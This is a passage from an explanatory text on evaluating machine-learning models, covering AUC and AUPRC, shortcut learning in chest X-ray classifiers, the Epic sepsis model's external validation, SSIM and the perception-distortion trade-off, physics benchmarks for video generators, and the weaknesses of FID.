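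Choosing models by AUPRC can also favour groups in which the condition is common, because their members have most of the high scores. McDermott and colleagues simulated two groups with prevalences of 5% and 1%. Repeatedly choosing the change that most improved AUPRC helped the 5% group and, in the more realistic version, worsened the ranking in the 1% group. Choosing by AUC improved the ranking in both groups. On four real datasets the effect was mild, and the results were mixed where the groups had similar prevalences.

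The two papers are compatible, despite their titles. Saito and Rehmsmeier were concerned with what readers conclude from a plot. McDermott and colleagues accept that a ROC curve can communicate badly when positive cases are rare, but they object to selecting models by AUPRC for that reason alone. A study can report both AUC, for the ranking, and precision at the threshold and prevalence expected in use.

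### Recognising the hospital instead of the disease

Even the right metric does not show whether a classifier's ranking will hold on new data. In Zech and colleagues' study, a network trained on X-rays from the NIH and Mount Sinai had an AUC of 0.931 on held-out patients from those two systems, but only 0.815 on X-rays from a third, the Indiana University network.

The results showed signs of a problem even without the Indiana data. The network's AUC was 0.805 on the Mount Sinai test patients alone and 0.733 on the NIH ones. Pooling the two groups raised it to 0.931 because pneumonia was much more common at Mount Sinai. In nearly three-quarters of the pairs of sick and healthy patients, the sick patient was from Mount Sinai and the healthy one was from the NIH, so the network could rank those pairs correctly by recognising the hospital. Ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient,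 without using the X-rays, gave an AUC of 0.861.

A network trained to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from was right for more than 99.9% of the images from each of the two hospitals. One clue was a metal token that technicians put in the picture to mark left or right, but most regions of an NIH image were enough on their own to identify its source.

The researchers then tested directly whether networks exploited the hospital. They assembled five collections of 20,000 patients, with half from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, and varied only how the cases were divided between the hospitals:

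| Pneumonia at NIH / Mount Sinai | AUC on held-out patients | AUC at Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The better a network did on its own held-out patients, the worse it did at Indiana. A developer who chose among these networks by held-out AUC would have picked the one that transferred worst. The order in the last column is uncertain because Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases. However, the drop between the two columns was statistically significant for all four uneven collections.

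Using data from a single hospital does not remove the problem. Within Mount Sinai, a network could distinguish portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with 100% accuracy. Pneumonia rates were 41.1% on the wards and 32.8% in the emergency department, so where an X-ray was taken would have helped the network predict pneumonia.

COVID-19 produced an even more extreme version of this shortcut. Few X-rays of patients with the disease were available at first, so researchers often took positive images from one collection and negative images from another. A program that recognised only the collection could then reach an AUC of 1. The University of Washington's Allen School (2021) calls this worst-case confounding in its account of work by three of its researchers. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2021), DeGrave, Janizek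 and Lee tested whether published methods had this weakness. According to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, they built hundreds of models like those in the literature, and the models performed worse on new datasets. They built so many because training involves randomness, so the same instructions can produce quite different models.

### Models with equal scores

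A shortcut such as the hospital token raises the test score, so selecting the highest-scoring model favours models that use it. In other cases, good and bad models have the same score, so developers cannot use the test to choose between them. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models with equally good held-out performance. These models can behave very differently after a distribution shift.

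One of their examples is forecasting an epidemic. In a standard model, infections at first grow at a rate of β − 1/*D*, where β is the transmission rate and *D* is the number of days a person stays infectious. If infections are growing at a rate of 0.2 per day, then β = 0.3 and *D* = 10 fit, since 0.3 − 1/10 = 0.2, but so do β = 0.7 and *D* = 2. Both pairs match the early data equally well, but the model predicts that about 30% of the population will be infected at the peak with the first pair and less than 5% with the second.

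D'Amour and colleagues found the same problem in real genetic data from UK Biobank, a large British health study. They built 1,000 models to predict pressure inside the eye. Many genetic variants usually occur together, so a model can use one in place of another, and each model used a different selection. All did about equally well on held-out British participants, but their performance varied much more on participants classed as non-British. The rank correlation between performance on the two groups was only 0.135, so choosing the model with the best British score would have been little better than choosing at random for the non-British group.

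Deep networks had the same problem in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records. The researchers made small changes to the training, such as changing the random seed, the number from which a program generates its random choices. Fifty image classifiers that differed only in their seeds all had an accuracy close to 75.9% on the standard test, but this does not guarantee that they would behave the same way on other data.

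D'Amour and colleagues recommend adding stress tests for the behaviour an application requires. Developers can score subgroups separately, use data from a different source, or change one input detail that should not affect the answer. For a pneumonia model, they could cover the metal token and check whether the score changes. They would also need to repeat the tests after retraining, even if the held-out AUC stayed the same.

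### The Epic sepsis model

These problems matter most once hospitals are using a model. Epic Systems, which supplies health-record software to more than half of US hospitals and health systems, released a model in 2018 to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan's hospitals and found an AUC of 0.63.

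Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those hospitalisations, or 7%. At the study's threshold, the model raised alerts for 6,971 patients. It caught 843 of the sepsis cases and missed 1,709, which gives a recall of 33% and a precision of 12%. Only 183 of the 843 patients had not received timely antibiotics anyway.

The drop from Epic's figures comes from a different definition of sepsis as well as a change of hospital. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic identified cases partly from billing codes and dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened. The Michigan researchers used clinical criteria and excluded scores recorded after an intervention. Epic's AUC may well have been correct for its own definition, but doctors need a warning before they have recognised the sepsis.

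Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a different type of model, trained on a clinical definition of sepsis, and hospitals can adjust it to their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters in four US health systems, with thresholds that gave a recall of 60%:

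| Health system | Sepsis rate | AUC | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 20% |

The new version was better than the old one at every site. On the same patients, the old version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 and its precision from 7% to 14%. But most of the new version's alerts were still false. MetroHealth had the highest AUC but not the highest precision, because sepsis was so rare there that only one alert in five was right.

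All four systems had adjusted the model to their own past patients before the test. The results therefore show that it works on later patients at the same hospitals, which in Chollet's terms is local generalisation. They don't show how well the unadjusted model would work at a new hospital. The results also exclude patients who developed sepsis in the first hour before a blood count was available, because Epic considers the scores unreliable for them. At Michigan these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases.

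The AUC also depends on what counts as a correct prediction. In the table, an alert counts as correct if it came at any time before sepsis began. Wong, Currey and colleagues also checked whether sepsis followed within four hours of each score. By that standard the AUC was between 0.75 and 0.86, and staff would have had to check 24 to 69 alerts to find one case.

### The claim that a high AUC supports

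A model with a high AUC will probably score a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, provided both come from data like the test data and are labelled by the same rules. The data must also have the same mix of sources, since pooling two hospitals was enough to raise the pneumonia network's AUC from about 0.8 or less to 0.93.

Testing at more hospitals extends the claim to more kinds of data, but it can't show that the model detects the disease. Zech and colleagues point out that many X-rays of collapsed lungs also show the chest tube that doctors insert as treatment. A model could learn to detect the tube, which is easier to spot than the collapse. Because hospitals everywhere use chest tubes, its AUC could stay high in repeated external validations. But the model could miss collapsed lungs in an emergency department, where patients have not yet been treated. Detecting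 that failure would require a test set that includes X-rays taken before treatment.

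## SSIM: comparing an image with its target

Some systems are meant to produce one particular image, the target. A program that compresses a photograph should give back the original, and a program that removes noise should recover the noise-free picture. SSIM scores the output by comparing small patches of it with the patches at the same positions in the target.

The usual measure before SSIM was mean squared error (MSE), the average of the squared differences between matching pixels. Many papers report it on a logarithmic scale as PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio), where higher is better. MSE measures the size of the errors but ignores their pattern. Wang, Bovik and colleagues (2004), in *Image Quality Assessment*, showed why this matters by altering a photograph of a boat in five ways, each with an MSE of about 210:

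| Change | SSIM |
|---|---|
| Brightness shifted evenly | 0.990 |
| Contrast stretched | 0.917 |
| Black and white specks added | 0.775 |
| Blurred | 0.705 |
| Heavily compressed as a JPEG | 0.695 |

All five versions have the same MSE. The first two keep nearly all the detail of the original, but blurring and compression permanently destroy some of it.

### The formula

SSIM multiplies three terms. For a patch *x* of the target and the matching patch *y* of the output, they are

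$$l=\frac{2\mu_x\mu_y+C_1}{\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+C_1}\qquad c=\frac{2\sigma_x\sigma_y+C_2}{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+C_2}\qquad s=\frac{\sigma_{xy}+C_3}{\sigma_x\sigma_y+C_3}$$

where μ is the average pixel value, σ is the standard deviation and σ*ₓᵧ* is the covariance. The luminance term *l* compares average brightness, and the contrast term *c* compares how much the pixels vary. The structure term *s* is close to a correlation coefficient. It is high when the two patches are light and dark in the same places, and negative when one is light where the other is dark.

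The constants keep the fractions stable when the values are near zero. For pixels from 0 to 255, Wang and colleagues set *C*₁ = (0.01 × 255)² ≈ 6.5, *C*₂ = (0.03 × 255)² ≈ 58.5 and *C*₃ = *C*₂/2, which simplifies the product to

$$\text{SSIM}=\frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y+C_1)(2\sigma_{xy}+C_2)}{(\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+C_1)(\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+C_2)}$$

The program calculates SSIM in a window of 11 × 11 pixels, giving more weight to pixels near the centre. It slides the window across the image one pixel at a time and averages the results. Identical images score 1.

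### Four striped pixels

Suppose the target patch is four pixels with the values 80, 120, 80 and 120, part of a pattern of fine stripes. With equal weights, its mean is 100 and its variance is 400. Here are three possible outputs:

| Output | Change | MSE | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 140, 100, 140 | Brighter | 400 | 0.98 |
| 100, 100, 100, 100 | Blurred to plain grey | 400 | 0.13 |
| 120, 80, 120, 80 | Shifted by one pixel | 1,600 | −0.86 |

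For the brighter patch, the contrast and structure terms are both 1, so SSIM equals the luminance term, (2 × 100 × 120 + 6.5)/(100² + 120² + 6.5) = 0.98. The grey patch has the right mean but zero variance and zero covariance with the target, so its SSIM is 58.5/(400 + 58.5) = 0.13. SSIM therefore distinguishes the two outputs, although their MSE is the same.

In the last row, the fine stripes have moved by one pixel. A person would barely notice, but the shifted patch has a far lower SSIM score than the grey patch, which has no stripes.

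### Agreement with human ratings

To test SSIM, Wang and colleagues compressed 29 photographs to various degrees with JPEG and JPEG2000 and asked people to rate the 344 results. SSIM predicted the ratings better than PSNR and two other metrics on every criterion they used. This is good evidence that SSIM works for judging compression, but the study collected no ratings for other kinds of damage. Wang and colleagues warned that metrics often work well on one type of distortion and much less well across several.

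Nilsson and Akenine-Möller (2020), in *Understanding SSIM*, looked for cases in which SSIM gives implausible values and found that it exaggerates differences between dark areas. A black image and one whose pixels all have the value 2 look the same to most people, but their SSIM is only 0.62. The same difference between values of 255 and 253 gives an SSIM of more than 0.999. In a JPEG example, slight differences in the dark regions dominated the result, although the worst damage was in the detailed regions.

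Differences in colour can cause the opposite error, a score that is too high. Programs usually convert images to greyscale before calculating SSIM, so two colours with the same grey value count as identical. Nilsson and Akenine-Möller produced pairs of plainly different colours with an SSIM of about 0.99.

A blurred image can also score well. Blur changes little in smooth areas such as a clear sky, because neighbouring pixels there are already alike, and the high scores in these areas can raise the average for the whole image. In one heavily blurred photograph, SSIM was high in the middle of the sun, which had become much dimmer, and low in dark areas that had hardly changed.

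Small shifts and rotations lower SSIM because it compares pixels at fixed positions. A variant called CW-SSIM tolerates these changes better. But Nilsson and Akenine-Möller point out that this isn't always an improvement, since game designers usually want edges to be exactly where they placed them.

They also question whether SSIM is based on human vision. They review earlier studies which found that SSIM without its constants is closely related to MSE calculated in the same small windows, except when overall brightness changes. Their examples show that SSIM can fail badly, but not how often, because they chose many of the examples to show it failing. They accept that SSIM often detects the same differences as people do.

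### Why the most accurate image can look fake

Blau and Michaeli (2017) proved in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* that part of these problems would remain whatever formula replaced SSIM's.

Suppose a program has to enlarge a small photograph in which the stripes above have merged into grey. The original pixels were equally likely to be 80, 120, 80, 120 or 120, 80, 120, 80. If the program outputs plain grey, its MSE is always 400. If it draws sharp stripes at random, its MSE is 0 half the time and 1,600 the other half, for an average of 800. Grey also scores better on SSIM, with 0.13 against an average of 0.07 for the stripes. A program trained on either measure will therefore learn to blur.

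Blau and Michaeli define realism by how closely the program's outputs, taken together, resemble real images. Imagine a judge who sees either a real image or an output, with equal probability, and has to say which it is. The best possible judge is right with probability

$$p=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,d_{TV}$$

where *d*_TV is the total variation distance between the two distributions. It is 0 if outputs and real images are equally common in every variety, and 1 if they have nothing in common. The perception-distortion function gives the smallest distance *d* that any program can reach while keeping its average error at or below *D*:

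$$P(D)=\min_{\hat X}\ d\big(p_X,\,p_{\hat X}\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(X,\hat X)\big]\le D$$

Here *X* is the original, *X̂* is the output and Δ is the error measure, which could be MSE or 1 − SSIM.

In the stripes example, the program could draw stripes for a share *q* of the patches and output grey for the rest. Its average MSE is then 400 + 400*q*, and the best judge is right with probability 1 − *q*/2. At an MSE of 800 the judge can only guess, and at 400 the judge is always right. No program can achieve a lower MSE with the same chance of being caught, so between these two values any reduction in MSE makes the outputs easier to recognise as fake.

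The general proof has two main steps. First, allowing a larger error only adds programs to choose from, so *P*(*D*) can never rise as *D* rises. The second step mixes the best programs for two error levels by picking one of them at random for each image. The average error of this mixture lies between the two levels. For the usual distance measures, the mixture is no further from real images than the weighted average of the two programs' distances. The curve of *P*(*D*) therefore never rises above a straight line between two of its points. Since the curve also never rises with *D*, it is steepest at the low-error end, where a small gain in accuracy requires giving up the most realism.

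Blau and Michaeli show that when a damaged image could have come from several originals, no error measure can guarantee that the most accurate program is also perfectly realistic, so none can rule out a trade-off between accuracy and realism. A measure may avoid the trade-off for one collection of images, but an arbitrarily small change to the collection can bring it back.

Perfect realism never requires more than twice the lowest possible error, at least when error is measured by MSE. In the example, the program achieves perfect realism by drawing at random from the originals that could have produced the damaged image, which doubles the error from 400 to 800.

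Blau and Michaeli also compared 16 programs that enlarge photographs fourfold. Among the best programs, the more accurate ones scored lower on realism, and this held for all six error measures they used. They measured realism with NIQE, an automatic metric that needs no target. This part of the evidence therefore depends on another proxy, although NIQE had agreed well with human ratings in a contest on the same task.

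### LPIPS: comparing network features

LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) is the best-known attempt to improve on SSIM. Richard Zhang and colleagues introduced it in 2018. It passes both images through a network trained to recognise objects and compares the features that the network computes at several layers:

$$\text{LPIPS}(x,y)=\sum_{l}\frac{1}{N_l}\sum_{p}\sum_{k}a_{lk}\big(f_{lpk}(x)-f_{lpk}(y)\big)^2$$

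Here *f* is the value of feature *k* at position *p* in layer *l*, after scaling the features at each position to a standard length. *N* is the number of positions in the layer, and *a* is a weight fitted to human judgements. Lower scores mean greater similarity. Zhang and colleagues collected the judgements by showing people an image patch with two distorted versions and asking which was closer to the original. Network features predicted the answers better than SSIM or PSNR did.

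Like other learned metrics, LPIPS is less reliable on unfamiliar data, such as medical scans. As with other neural networks, tiny, invisible changes designed to mislead it can greatly alter its score. It can also miss differences between images. Blau and Michaeli note that the early layers of a network often give different images the same features, so a distance based on those features treats the images as identical.

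Measuring the distance between network features does not remove the trade-off either, though the trade-off tends to be milder for such measures. One of the six error measures in the comparison of enlargement programs was of this kind, and it showed the same pattern. *An Introduction to Neural Data Compression* (2022) concludes that a better similarity measure alone will not rid compressed images of artefacts.

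### Video models and falling objects

Companies have promoted video generators as potential world models, systems that can predict how a scene will develop. Kang, Yue and colleagues (2025) tested this in *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model*, using simulated balls, bars and jars. Because a simulator produced every video, each had one correct continuation to compare with the generator's output.

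In one experiment, each scene contained a red ball and four of eight types of object, which allows 70 combinations. The researchers trained models on 6, 30 or 60 combinations and tested them on 10 others. People then marked the videos that looked physically wrong. These are the results on the unseen combinations:

| Combinations in training | SSIM | PSNR | LPIPS | Abnormal videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
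| 6 | 0.943 | 25.5 | 0.082 | 67% |
| 30 | 0.950 | 27.1 | 0.065 | 18% |
| 60 | 0.951 | 27.3 | 0.062 | 10% |

All the scores ranked the three models correctly. But SSIM rose by only 0.008 while the share of abnormal videos fell from two-thirds to a tenth. SSIM probably changed so little because most of each frame is empty background, so a ball that flies the wrong way affects few windows. LPIPS changed more, falling by about a quarter, but it was also a poor measure of how much the physics had improved. On combinations from the training data, LPIPS was slightly worse for the 60-combination model than for the 6-combination one (0.035 against 0.028), although the 60-combination model produced fewer abnormal videos.

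The number of training videos grew along with the number of combinations, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from variety alone. Model size also mattered, since 24% of the videos produced by a smaller model trained on all 60 combinations were abnormal.

For simpler scenes, Kang and colleagues measured the speed of the balls directly. The largest model they tested on all of these scenes had an average error of 0.012 on a ball moving at constant speed, close to the measurement error of 0.010. When the balls had sizes and speeds outside the training range, the error was 0.427, and more data or larger models did not reliably reduce it. Some slow balls reversed direction, apparently because the nearest training examples were fast balls moving the other way. Models trained on blue squares and red balls turned a blue ball into a square.

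The researchers conclude that video generation models fail to learn physical laws even when scaled up. Their results support this for the models they tested, which had at most 456 million parameters and trained only on simple shapes. Commercial models are much larger and train on far more varied video. Even the small models could combine familiar events in new ways, so they did more than reproduce training examples.

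### Physics-IQ and current video models

*Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (Motamed, Culp and colleagues, 2025) tested general-purpose models on real experiments, such as falling dominoes and liquids. Its benchmark, Physics-IQ, has 66 experiments filmed from three angles. A model receives the start of a scene and generates the next five seconds. The score depends mainly on where, when and how much things move, and less on pixel error.

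The team filmed every experiment twice, because even real repeats differ. If the moving areas in the two real videos overlap by 60%, and those in the generated video overlap with the real ones by 30%, the model gets half the available points for that component in the newest version of the benchmark.

The original study found that visual realism was largely unrelated to physical accuracy in models such as Sora, Runway and Pika. It covered only a handful of systems, so it could easily have missed a moderate relationship. The finding at least shows that a convincing video is weak evidence of correct physics.

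Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-IQ Verified*, checked the benchmark and found unclear prompts for 69 of its 198 test videos and irrelevant movement in 59. One prompt described a rubber duck sitting on a table, and the model Wan 2.2 added a hand that touched it. This lowers the score, but it breaks no law of physics. After correcting the prompts and videos, the researchers tested six models, with 100 as the level of a real repeat:

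| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Grok Imagine Video | 34.8 |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 33.4 |
| Wan 2.2 | 32.2 |
| Cosmos3-Nano | 29.1 |
| Sora 2 | 26.5 |
| P-Video | 25.3 |

The corrections reversed the order of 4 of the 15 pairs of models, so small differences in the table mean little. Wan 2.2 scored 34.8 with the old prompts, level with the winner. Sora 2 scored 40.6 with the old prompts in a single run in October 2025 but 15.7 in April 2026. The researchers confirmed the drop but did not explain it. On the original benchmark, the highest published score was 62.6, from a system that used a second model to guide the video generator.

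These figures show that models in the first half of 2026 still predicted real experiments far less accurately than repeating the experiment would. They don't show that the models get two-thirds of physics wrong, because Physics-IQ can penalise a video that is physically possible but differs from the recording, as Rädsch and colleagues acknowledge. BLEU penalises a correct paraphrase in much the same way.

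*WorldModelBench* (2025) avoids this by checking videos for violations of five principles, such as objects floating or passing through each other. A video doesn't have to match a recording to pass, but it can also pass without predicting what would actually happen. Another complication is that an apple may fall in a video only because the text prompt said so, as *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) points out.

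Some researchers are more optimistic. *Can World Simulators Reason?* (2025) cites Google's Veo 3, which can generate a basketball bouncing downstairs with realistic gravity and momentum. A survey, *World Models* (2026), concludes that current models have learned patterns that usually agree with physics, but that they do not enforce its laws. This is consistent with both the realistic basketball and the low Physics-IQ score. To tell a learned pattern from a law, researchers need to vary conditions such as speed and mass beyond the training data and measure the motion itself, as Kang and colleagues did.

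### When to use SSIM

SSIM is most useful when there is one correct image and the output lines up with it. An engineer can use it to compare compression settings on the same photographs, which is close to the task Wang and colleagues tested it on. It also suits noise removal when the clean original is available. A high average SSIM on held-out photographs shows that the program restores similar photographs with similar damage, which is local generalisation.

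Blau and Michaeli recommend reporting both an accuracy measure and a realism measure, and choosing the balance between them to suit the use. In a holiday photograph, invented but plausible grass may look better than a blur. In a medical scan, invented detail could look like a tumour, so accuracy matters more. *An Overview of Rate-Distortion-Perception Theory* (2026) describes how researchers have extended this analysis to compression, where file size is a further constraint.

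## FID: comparing sets of images

SSIM needs a target image, but many image generators don't have one. A portrait generator, for example, can produce many good faces, and no single photograph is the right answer. FID therefore compares a large set of generated images with a large set of real ones. Lower values are better, and 0 means the two sets match on everything FID measures.

*GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues, 2017) introduced FID to evaluate generative adversarial networks (GANs). A GAN has a generator, which makes images, and a discriminator, which learns to tell them from real ones. Researchers now also use FID for diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in steps.

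### Calculating FID

The calculation starts with Inception-v3, a network trained to sort photographs from a large collection called ImageNet into categories such as dog breeds and musical instruments. A program passes each image through the network and keeps 2,048 numbers, called the image's features, from the layer just before the classification.

The program then calculates the mean and covariance of the features for each set. The covariance records how much each feature varies and which features vary together. Heusel and colleagues used all the training images for the real set and 50,000 images for the generated one. A mean and a covariance are all that is needed to define a Gaussian, the bell curve in many dimensions, so this step amounts to fitting a Gaussian to each set. FID is the distance between the two Gaussians:

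$$\text{FID}=\lVert\mu_r-\mu_g\rVert^2+\text{Tr}\Big(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2\,(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\Big)$$

Here μ is the mean, Σ is the covariance, *r* stands for real and *g* for generated, and Tr is the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. The formula gives the smallest average squared distance that the points of one Gaussian would have to move to turn it into the other. In *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances*, Wu (2026) traces the idea to a 1957 paper by Maurice Fréchet.

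With only one feature, the formula becomes

$$\text{FID}=(\mu_r-\mu_g)^2+(\sigma_r-\sigma_g)^2$$

where σ is the standard deviation. Suppose the feature is brightness, and the real images have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. One generator's images have a mean of 53 and a standard deviation of 10, so they are slightly too bright. Another's have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 7, so very dark and very bright images are too rare. Both generators have an FID of 9, although they have different faults.

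Heusel and colleagues tested FID by damaging photographs of celebrities. They added noise, blur, black rectangles, swirls, and black and white specks, and replaced up to 75% of the photographs with ImageNet images. FID rose with the amount of damage in every test. The Inception Score, an earlier metric that ignores the real images, sometimes stayed flat or improved as the damage increased.

### Different sets with an FID of zero

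Two distributions are identical only if they have the same averages of every kind, including averages of squares, cubes and higher powers. For practical reasons, Heusel and colleagues compared only the mean and covariance, so FID can miss large differences. Suppose one set of values is half −1 and half +1, and a second set follows a standard normal distribution. Both have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so the distance between them is 0. But about two-thirds of the values in the second set lie between −1 and +1, where the first set has none.

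Chen (2026) produced the same effect with images in *What FID Hides*. Chen adjusted the pixels of 512 random-noise images until the mean and covariance of their Inception features were close to those of real ImageNet images. The results still looked like noise, but their FID was 24.7, compared with 58.6 for 512 held-out real images. The real images scored so badly because 512 images are far too few to estimate the covariance of 2,048 features. The experiment shows that a low FID doesn't guarantee recognisable images, but not how often FID goes wrong in practice, because no ordinary generator would produce images like Chen's.

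According to *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* (Lee and Kim, 2026), Jayasumana and colleagues (2024) found that the Inception features of standard datasets fail statistical tests for a Gaussian distribution. They also found that distorting images more strongly can lower FID. Heusel and colleagues had found that FID rose with stronger distortion for the six kinds they tested, so FID's response probably depends on the kind of distortion.

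Jayasumana and colleagues proposed a replacement called CMMD. It takes features from CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, and replaces the Fréchet distance with the maximum mean discrepancy:

$$\text{MMD}^2=\mathbb{E}[k(x,x')]+\mathbb{E}[k(y,y')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)]$$

Here *x* and *x′* are random real images, *y* and *y′* are random generated ones, and *k* is a kernel, a function that measures how similar two images' features are. If the sets have the same distribution, images are as similar across the sets as within them, and the result is 0.

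This method can detect differences that FID misses. A common kernel is exp(−(*x* − *y*)²/2*h*²), where *h* sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. With *h* = 1, the squared discrepancy between the two sets of numbers above is 0.044. With *h* = 10, it is less than 0.00000001, which no realistic sample could distinguish from 0. Jia, Luo and colleagues (2026) make the same point about CMMD in *Evaluating Generative Models via One-Dimensional Code Distributions*. CMMD needs no Gaussian assumption, but with a badly chosen kernel it needs many more images to detect a difference. KID, an older metric that uses Inception features and a polynomial kernel of degree 3, would give 0 for these sets because the averages of their cubes also agree.

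### FID depends on the number of images

A finite sample makes FID too high on average. Even if a generator were perfect, the mean of *N* generated images would differ slightly from the true mean by chance. FID squares that difference, so errors in opposite directions add up instead of cancelling. For each feature, the expected contribution is its variance divided by *N*, and errors in the covariance add more. Chong and Forsyth (2019), in *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them*, showed that

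$$\mathbb{E}[\text{FID}_N]\approx\text{FID}_\infty+\frac{K}{N}$$

where FID∞ is the value for an unlimited number of generated images. Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*, measured the effect for StyleGAN2, a well-known GAN:

| Images in each set | FID for faces | FID for cats |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 11.65 | 17.38 |
| 10,000 | 8.31 | 12.42 |
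| 50,000 | 5.30 | 8.25 |

The generators were the same in every row, but the FID for faces more than halved.

Using the same number of images for every generator does not fully solve the problem, because *K* differs between generators. Suppose generator A has an FID∞ of 5 and a *K* of 50,000, and generator B has an FID∞ of 5.5 and a *K* of 10,000. With 50,000 images, A scores 6.0 and B scores 5.7, so B ranks higher even though its FID∞ is worse. A ranks higher only above 80,000 images. Chong and Forsyth found a real example of this in two GANs with the same architecture, whose ranking reversed as the number of images changed.

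They proposed calculating FID for several sample sizes, fitting a straight line against 1/*N* and reading off the value at 1/*N* = 0. They tested this by using 50,000 images to predict the FID for 100,000, and the predictions were very accurate. They also advised researchers never to compare generators by ordinary FID. That is stricter than necessary when the gap is large, since a difference in *K* can't plausibly explain the gap between an FID of 5 and one of 50. But the gaps in published comparisons are often much smaller.

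FID may not reveal a difference between two sets of images when the samples are very small. *A Practical Guide to Sample-based Statistical Distances for Evaluating Generative Models* (2024) compared synthetic and real ImageNet images and found that FID clearly distinguished them only with more than about 2,000 images, while two other distances did so with fewer.

FID also depends on the software used to calculate it. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues calculated an FID of 5.30 for the faces with the original TensorFlow copy of Inception and 3.69 with the PyTorch copy, which has different parameters. Images also have to be resized before they enter the network, and common resizing functions leave jagged artefacts that change the score. Borji's survey *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2021) describes Clean FID, a program that standardises these choices. FIDs from two papers are therefore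 comparable only if both teams used the same number of images, copy of Inception and resizing method.

### Seat belts in portraits

Better estimates don't help if the features leave out what people care about. A recognition network learns to ignore differences that don't change an object's category. FID also uses features averaged over the whole image, and Jia and colleagues point out that this makes it less sensitive to local faults.

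Kynkäänniemi and colleagues studied which parts of an image most influenced FID, using FFHQ, a collection of face photographs. ImageNet has no category for faces or people, so Inception classified the portraits by other things it detected, such as a seat belt, a bow tie or a graduation cap. The most influential regions were usually those containing these objects, outside the face.

They then tested whether they could lower FID without improving the images. They generated 250,000 images, calculated a weight for each that would minimise FID, and drew 50,000 images with probabilities given by the weights. (For dogs they used fewer.) They did not change the generator or any of its images. As a check, they also calculated the Fréchet distance with CLIP features:

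| Images | FID before | FID after | CLIP distance before | CLIP distance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 5.30 | 1.78 | 2.76 | 2.64 |
| Cats | 8.25 | 3.05 | 8.94 | 7.98 |
| Cars | 5.65 | 2.11 | 7.75 | 7.33 |
| Places | 12.96 | 3.59 | 16.35 | 14.54 |
| Dogs | 10.25 | 5.92 | 4.25 | 4.04 |

FID fell by 42% to 72%, which would normally count as a breakthrough, but the CLIP distance fell by only 4% to 11%. The researchers saw no clear improvement in the images. Images with the highest and lowest weights had visible faults about equally often. Matching how often each ImageNet category was Inception's top prediction was enough on its own to lower FID by about 10%.

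This can also happen by accident. Projected FastGAN is a GAN whose discriminator uses a network already trained on ImageNet. When Kynkäänniemi and colleagues compared it with StyleGAN2 at similar FIDs, its faces were much more distorted. The CLIP distance correctly ranked StyleGAN2 as better. Training with this discriminator probably led the generator to reproduce details that matter for ImageNet categories, which improved its FID.

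### Human judgements of diffusion models

The best evidence that the features affect real rankings comes from Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*. They generated 100,000 images with each of 41 models, trained on four datasets. More than 1,000 paid participants gave 207,000 answers, judging one image at a time as real or fake. Each model was scored by how often people misjudged its images, with a higher error rate meaning more realistic images.

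Diffusion models had the highest error rates on three of the four datasets and did about as well as GANs on the fourth, FFHQ. But GANs often had better FIDs. Metrics based on Inception features correlated strongly with people's answers only on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny, simple images.

FID also measures variety, which the participants could not judge from one image at a time. The diffusion models might therefore have scored badly because their images were too similar to one another. Stein and colleagues checked this on ImageNet by calculating the Vendi score, a measure of variety, separately for each category. GigaGAN's variety was further from that of the training images than most diffusion models' was, but GigaGAN had a better FID. They also used the participants' answers for unusual real photographs to rule out that people were mistaking unusual images for fakes.

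Replacing Inception with DINOv2, a network trained on a large collection of images without labels, largely removed the disagreement. The formula stayed the same, so the features were the main cause. The choice of replacement matters. SwAV, which had been suggested earlier, did relatively poorly, and a larger CLIP network matched people's judgements better than a smaller one. The DINOv2 version gives more weight to realism than to variety. One diffusion model with settings that made its images realistic but repetitive still scored very well.

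The same problem affects FVD, the video version of FID. Lee and Kim blurred real videos using either the same blur in every frame or a new random blur in each frame, which makes the video flicker. With the usual network, which is trained to recognise actions, the FVD of the flickering videos was only 1.07 to 1.41 times that of the steady ones. With another video network, VideoMAE-v2, it was 2.77 to 3.63 times that of the steady ones.

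### Why more sampling steps can worsen FID

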